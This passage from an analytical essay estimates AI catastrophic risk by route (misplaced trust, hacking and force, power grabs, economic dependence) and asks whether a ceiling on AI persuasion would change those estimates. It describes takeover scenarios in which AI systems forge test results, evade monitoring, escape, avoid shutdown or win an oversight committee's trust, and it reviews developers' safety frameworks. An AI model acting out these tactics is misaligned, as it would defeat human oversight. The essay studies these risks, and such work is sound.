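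A state can therefore still fear its people even if it doesn't need their money. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could detect revolts early and suppress them with drones. Elections are a more promising protection. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners also have the support of working relatives and former colleagues, which a population without jobs would not have.

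*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) observes that the people with the most political influence are often those who don't pay their fair share of tax. This suggests that the link between taxes and political power is even weaker, which counts against Drago and Laine's mechanism. But it offers little reassurance, since these people are mostly owners of capital.

The table lists the main differences between oil and AI, some of which make the comparison too gloomy and some not gloomy enough.

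| | Oil | AI | Danger from AI, compared with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Runs out, so rulers have a reason to diversify | Keeps improving | Greater |
| Need for people | Rulers still need soldiers, officials and some workers | Could eventually replace most of them | Greater |
| Other countries | Most still depend on their citizens | All could change at once | Greater |
| Competition | The owner of an oil field keeps it | Rivals can build a better or cheaper model | Smaller, if prices fall and customers gain |
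| Institutions beforehand | Often weak | Strong in many of the countries that will use AI most | Smaller |

The last row matters most for rich democracies. In a model of resource-rich regions described by Princeton University, places with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the resource curse. But an outside shock can push even a diversified region into dependence that it may then struggle to get out of. The sudden loss of most paid work could well be such a shock.

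### Handing over authority on purpose

People may also give AI authority knowingly, mainly because it performs well or because their rivals use it. The AI doesn't need to argue for more authority in either case. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. That record makes it hard to insist on human drivers, and a similar record in medicine or public budgeting would be just as hard to ignore. In *AI 2027*, officials who refuse to use the AI adviser fall behind those who accept it.

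In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how far this should go. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the issue in an October lecture at Harvard, where he said the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry think this is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus.

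*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reports that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributes this to unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. She cites a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured leaving decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

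The rival executives she quoted did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

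Amodei answered on the day of the report that he does not believe people should surrender free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said he opposes AI that governs society but often favours AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops its successors without enough human supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address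 his earlier remarks.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

The companies' leaders agree in principle that AI should not govern people. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for any single task, but it becomes less clear when AI designs the drugs, writes the software, drafts the budget and advises the minister, because people may then decide very little even though nobody voted to let AI govern. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no company has a workable plan for avoiding this if it builds superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that organisations, whatever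 their original goal, end up "giving more of oneself to it". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that a worker at a large AI lab told her rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but he saw no other option. If people building the technology feel they have no choice, their customers are unlikely to feel they have more.

### Whether people could change course

Narayanan and Kapoor have better arguments against this route than a limit on persuasion. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give voters and companies time to notice and correct problems. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. If so, institutions would still need people, and the main premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* would be false.

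Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would counter it, such as societies arguing, organising and fighting back. There are already signs of such resistance. In a 2026 survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, though it is easier to oppose a local data centre than to turn down a cheaper and better service. But Jedlička also expects the struggle over AI to bring major social conflict, which could itself do great harm.

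Time helps only if people see what is happening while they can still act, and the most obvious warning sign, falling wages, may come late. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, technology that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages also grow at first, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Workers in such an economy would be getting richer for most of the time when they could most easily change its direction. Skorburg thinks AI's unreliability protects us from a sudden takeover for now. But he argues that to make AI reliable, companies will mostly have to rebuild human work around it, which worries him more than a rebellion does.

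Slow adoption is a strong objection to any claim that economic dependence will lead to loss of control within a few years, but a weaker one to claims about several decades, because *Gradual Disempowerment* already assumes a slow process.

Another objection is that people will keep legal control. Shareholders will own the AI companies, voters will still choose governments, and laws can require human approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, also denies that AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If human officials remain, they can object to orders.

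Kulveit and colleagues reply that legal rights can outlast the power behind them. English landowners entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Using one institution to correct another may also only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people stop depending on employers but become dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Foreign competition would put pressure on cautious countries too. As an invented example, suppose one country keeps human approval for important decisions and grows by 3% a year, while an equally large rival drops it and grows by 6%. After 25 years the rival's economy is about twice as large, and the cautious country's voters may conclude that requiring human approval slows growth too much.

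The objection is strongest against the claim that AI systems would end up in charge. A small group of owners might well keep control of the machines and the income, as rulers of oil-rich states do. This would hardly help everyone else, and the result would look more like a power grab than an AI takeover.

It may also be wrong to call a change a catastrophe if people knowingly choose it. Passengers don't lose their freedom when an autopilot flies the plane, and a society that let AI run its hospitals and power grid might reasonably be glad it did. Kulveit and colleagues would still regret that humanity could no longer direct its resources, even if living standards rose. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live could disagree.

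However, a society might never make this choice as a whole. Each company and ministry would decide about its own work, often because a competitor had already handed work to AI. It also matters whether people could take the authority back. A city that dislikes its driverless taxis can ban them and hire drivers, as long as enough people still know how to drive. Once AI runs the army, the courts and the food supply, and no human has the skills to replace it, people can't undo the choice even if they all regret it.

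## How much the dispute should change estimates of catastrophic risk

Catastrophe here means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, either to AI systems or to a few people who use them. A limit on how persuasive AI can be would hardly slow a drift into economic dependence, but it could prevent an AI from winning the trust of officials. The effect of such a limit on the total risk therefore depends on how likely each route to catastrophe is and how much each route needs persuasion or foresight.

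### Adding up the routes

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe by a given route if the ceiling claim is false, and *m* the fraction of that probability that remains if the claim is true. If every catastrophe belongs to exactly one route, the total risk under a ceiling is the sum of *p* × *m* over the routes. To avoid overlap, one can assign each catastrophe to the route that first made the loss of control irreversible. For example, if officials hand an army to an AI they trust and it later kills them, the catastrophe counts under misplaced trust rather than force.

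All the numbers in the table are invented. The moderate fractions reflect the view that most scenarios would still be possible under a ceiling, and the sceptical ones reflect the view that takeover needs a lot of persuasion and foresight.

| Route | Risk without a ceiling | Moderate *m* | Risk left | Sceptical *m* | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust a misaligned AI | 4% | 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.2 | 0.8% |
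| AI uses hacking and force | 3% | 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| People use AI to seize power | 2% | 0.85 | 1.7% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Economic dependence | 1% | 1 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% |
| Total | 10% | | 8.2% | | 4.3% |

The fractions for misplaced trust differ most. In the earlier example, where an AI needed six favourable decisions, an AI with a lobbyist's skill was about a third as likely as a superhuman persuader to get all six. If both could try once more after each refusal, the less skilled AI was about four-fifths as likely. The moderate fraction of 0.7 is based on the assumption that the AI usually gets second chances. A sceptic might choose 0.2 because refusals tend to be final and an AI under the total cap could not spend hours a day with every senior official.

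Someone who gives the ceiling claim a 50% chance should put the risk halfway between the totals with and without a ceiling, which is 9.1% with the moderate fractions and 7.15% with the sceptical ones. Settling the question would move the moderate estimate by 0.9 percentage points, to 10% or 8.2%, and the sceptical estimate by 2.85 points, to 10% or 4.3%.

Most evidence would only partly settle the question. An experiment that raised the probability of a ceiling from 50% to 70% would lower the moderate estimate by about 0.4 percentage points and the sceptical one by about 1.1. Confirmation also changes little for people who are already confident. If a sceptic gives the ceiling claim a 90% chance, learning that it is true lowers their risk estimate by only 0.6 points, while learning that it is false raises it by 5.1.

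### When one route closes

The calculation assumes that a plotter who fails on one route gives up. But an AI that can't win an oversight committee's trust might escape and use force instead, and the chief executive in Kastner's scenario could stage a coup if his political campaign failed. If a third of the risk that a ceiling removes returned through other routes, the total under a ceiling would be 8.8% instead of 8.2% with the moderate fractions, and 6.2% instead of 4.3% with the sceptical ones. The removal test already lets an AI change its plan within a scenario, so anyone estimating *m* has to avoid counting the same change twice.

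Switching has drawbacks for the AI, though. An AI that escapes loses its developer's hardware and may alert people who had trusted it. If overseers knew that no AI could talk them into anything, they could also spend more time looking for forged test results and stolen passwords, which would lower the risk on the other routes.

The routes also affect each other over time, because a society that avoids an early takeover is still exposed to slower dangers. This hardly matters when the total risk is 10%, but it matters a great deal when the total is high. Suppose someone gives takeovers and power grabs a combined chance of 90%, and expects half of the societies that avoid both to lose control through economic dependence, which adds 5%. If a ceiling cut the 90% to 45%, the other 55% of societies would avoid the early dangers, but half of them would lose control later. The total would then be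 72.5%, rather than the 50% obtained by adding the original 5% to 45%.

### What a ceiling would suggest about other abilities

A ceiling might also lower every *p*. If great intelligence brings little advantage in persuasion and forecasting, it may bring less than people expect in negotiation, military planning or even science.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that intelligence brings low returns in nearly everything a takeover requires, and that every route would then be half as likely. Suppose also that a ceiling has a 90% chance of existing if returns are low and a 40% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, discovering a ceiling would raise the probability of low returns to

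0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%.

Discovering that there is no ceiling would lower it to 4%. Including this indirect effect lowers the moderate total under a ceiling from 8.2% to about 6.9%, a drop of 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 points from the direct effect.

AI's success in mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence against the view that returns are low everywhere. Top forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, and it solved one. If such a success is five times as likely when returns are high, the probability of low returns falls from 20% to about 5% before anyone learns whether persuasion has a ceiling. Discovering a ceiling would then raise that probability only to 10%, and the moderate total would be 7.8%, which removes most of the indirect effect.

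Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they always expected machines to far surpass people at a few chess-like tasks, and that mathematics is one of them. But they expected the list of such tasks to be short, and research mathematics is a large and difficult field to add to it.

Both points can be right if returns are high in technical work and low in politics. A ceiling would then be a reason to lower the estimates for routes that depend on committees and elections, but hardly for those that depend on hacking and force. AI research, which drives a fast takeoff, seems to count as technical work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models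 was low.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Nobody has published estimates for exactly these four routes, but a survey from August 2020 comes close. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that had happened. Seventy-five replied. The options were:

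- a single hostile superintelligence that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AIs that learn to seek influence and eventually slip out of human control
- AIs that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people actually want
- a war that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse
- anything else

On average, respondents gave about 15% to each of the five named scenarios and 25% to anything else. By these weights, a ceiling that ruled out the hostile superintelligence, the scenario closest to Bostrom's AI with its superpowers, would remove about 15% of the risk, or about 30% if it also ruled out the influence-seeking AIs. To reach the 57% reduction in the sceptical column, it would also have to prevent many wars and misuses, or much of what respondents put under "anything else".

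Respondents disagreed widely around these averages. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and the typical respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. All of them had chosen to work on these dangers. Clarke and colleagues also concede that their scenarios were not cleanly separate, and that their definition of a catastrophe included cases where humanity suffers because it used AI too little. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the hostile superintelligence scenario, which suggests that the field was already relying less on the superpowers story.

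*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) explores the limits of collaboration between opponents, using a Forecasting Research Institute project on what might change people's minds. In spring 2023 the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, but covered a broader set of disasters that included very low human well-being.

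The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A ceiling on persuasion is relevant mainly to the last two. Even with the sceptical fractions, it would lower the worried group's estimate only from 20% to 8.6%, still about 70 times the sceptics' figure.

Few other questions would change estimates much more. Participants looked for questions that events by 2030 would answer and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI able to survive on its own, for instance by avoiding shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. To illustrate the effect of its more informative questions, the institute described someone whose estimate is 25%, with a one-in-five chance of falling to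 6.2% and otherwise rising to 29.7%. If the same person gave the ceiling claim even odds, settling it would move their estimate to 22.5% or 27.5% with the moderate fractions, and to 15% or 35% with the sceptical ones. The claim is therefore a fairly minor question unless someone accepts the sceptical fractions, which make it one of the better ones to settle.

Kastner reports that his colleagues at the AI Futures Project guess the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, provided that no AI takeover happens first, and higher if a small group could do it together. Someone who gives AI takeover a 50% chance would have to halve these figures before adding them to the total. The high end is far above the 2% in the table, but using it would change the effect of a ceiling only a little. If power grabs had a 20% chance and the other routes stayed the same, the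 total would be 28%, and a ceiling would remove 16% of that total with the moderate fractions, compared with 18% when power grabs have a 2% chance.

All these estimates concern future AI, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed current models for METR. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

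Limited capabilities are reassuring only until they improve. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A ceiling on persuasive ability would make the reassurance permanent for persuasion, but not for hacking or hiding from monitors.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

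Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. Nobody has either for AI catastrophe, so the published figures are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the effects of policies are just as uncertain, and that a restriction meant to reduce the danger could increase it.

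"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. The paper does not class nuclear war as speculative, because the uncertainty about it comes mostly from how unpredictable the future is, and further observation would not remove much of it.

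The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are no firmer. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The Project concedes that the risk from AI is harder to estimate but considers this a difference of degree. It also points out that at the beginning of March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are very uncertain should act as if they were certain of being safe.

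That accusation is unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing for many kinds of shocks, including some from AI. But the group is right that declining to state a probability doesn't avoid the decision about how much to prepare, since a government that spends nothing on a danger is treating it as small.

The gap between 0.12% and 20%, after eight weeks of discussion among careful people, is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about totals. The complaint applies less to the proportion of the total that a ceiling would remove. Two people whose totals are 1% and 20% can both accept that a ceiling would remove 18% of their total. But these proportions are also personal judgements, based largely on reading stories about events that haven't happened. Reasonable readers of those stories might choose proportions as far apart as 18% and 57%, and the true figure could lie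 outside that range.

Asking more experts may not improve the estimates much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning about the dangers makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in another survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had asked about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Estimating the risk from each route separately at least answers that objection, because readers can see which step they dispute.

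### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes that version's highest level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their interests. This level describes superpersuasion, including the ceiling claim's condition about self-interest.

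In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, which is different from arguing that persuasion has a limit. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to handle part of the problem but found the argument for removal "entirely unpersuasive".

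In May 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The document covers four systemic risks. For the other three (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control), OpenAI defines three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. OpenAI still describes its older framework, which doesn't include persuasion, as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

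Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company took precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps this level. It also adds lower thresholds for weapons and misalignment, meant to catch significant risks earlier, but none for manipulation. A month before that version, the company had described the manipulation level as exploratory too.

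Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has no separate section on persuasion. It deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

These choices fit the scenarios fairly well in one respect. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe a model that evades monitoring, hides flaws that survive expert review and acquires resources while people try to stop it. Agent-4 and U3 do all three, and none of these actions requires persuasive skill.

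But both companies think of manipulation mainly as something outsiders do with a released model, such as interfering in an election. Google DeepMind classes it as misuse, and requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when a model is available outside the company. Its separate rules for misalignment cover high-risk internal use, but the abilities that trigger them are stealth, situational awareness and skill at AI research. A model that manipulated its own overseers might therefore not trigger any manipulation threshold. Monitoring after release would also come too late in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 wins the Oversight Committee's trust months before the public can use it.

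### Where the ceiling should affect decisions

With either set of fractions, a substantial part of the risk remains even if persuasion has a ceiling, and many safeguards are worth having whether or not it does. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of policies that help in any future includes early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

A ceiling matters more when a policy reduces one danger but increases another. Suppose that merging all of a country's AI projects would halve the risk of misplaced trust, because developers would no longer be rushing to beat domestic rivals. Suppose it would also raise the risk of a power grab by 50%, because fewer people would control the strongest models. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before.

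| | Change in misplaced trust | Change in power grabs | Net change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | −2.0 points | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Ceiling, moderate fractions | −1.4 | +0.85 | −0.55 |
| Ceiling, sceptical fractions | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The merger is a good idea in the first two cases and a slightly bad one in the third. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose concentrating AI in a few hands. A ceiling on persuasion strengthens their case, but in this example it reverses the decision only for someone who also thinks takeover depends heavily on persuasion.

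Researchers could learn a lot by testing that dependence directly. Under a ceiling, changing *m* for misplaced trust from 0.7 to 0.2 lowers the total risk by two points, slightly more than the ceiling does with the moderate fractions. The test would also be ethical, unlike an experiment in which an AI talks people into ruining themselves. Human experts, with no more than human skill at argument, could play the misaligned AI and be allowed to forge test results and flood a mock oversight committee with reports. If most committees approved the next model anyway, 0.2 would look much too low. The committee members would know that a mistake could do no serious harm, so the organisers would have to give them a reason to be careful, such as a large payment for catching the forgery.
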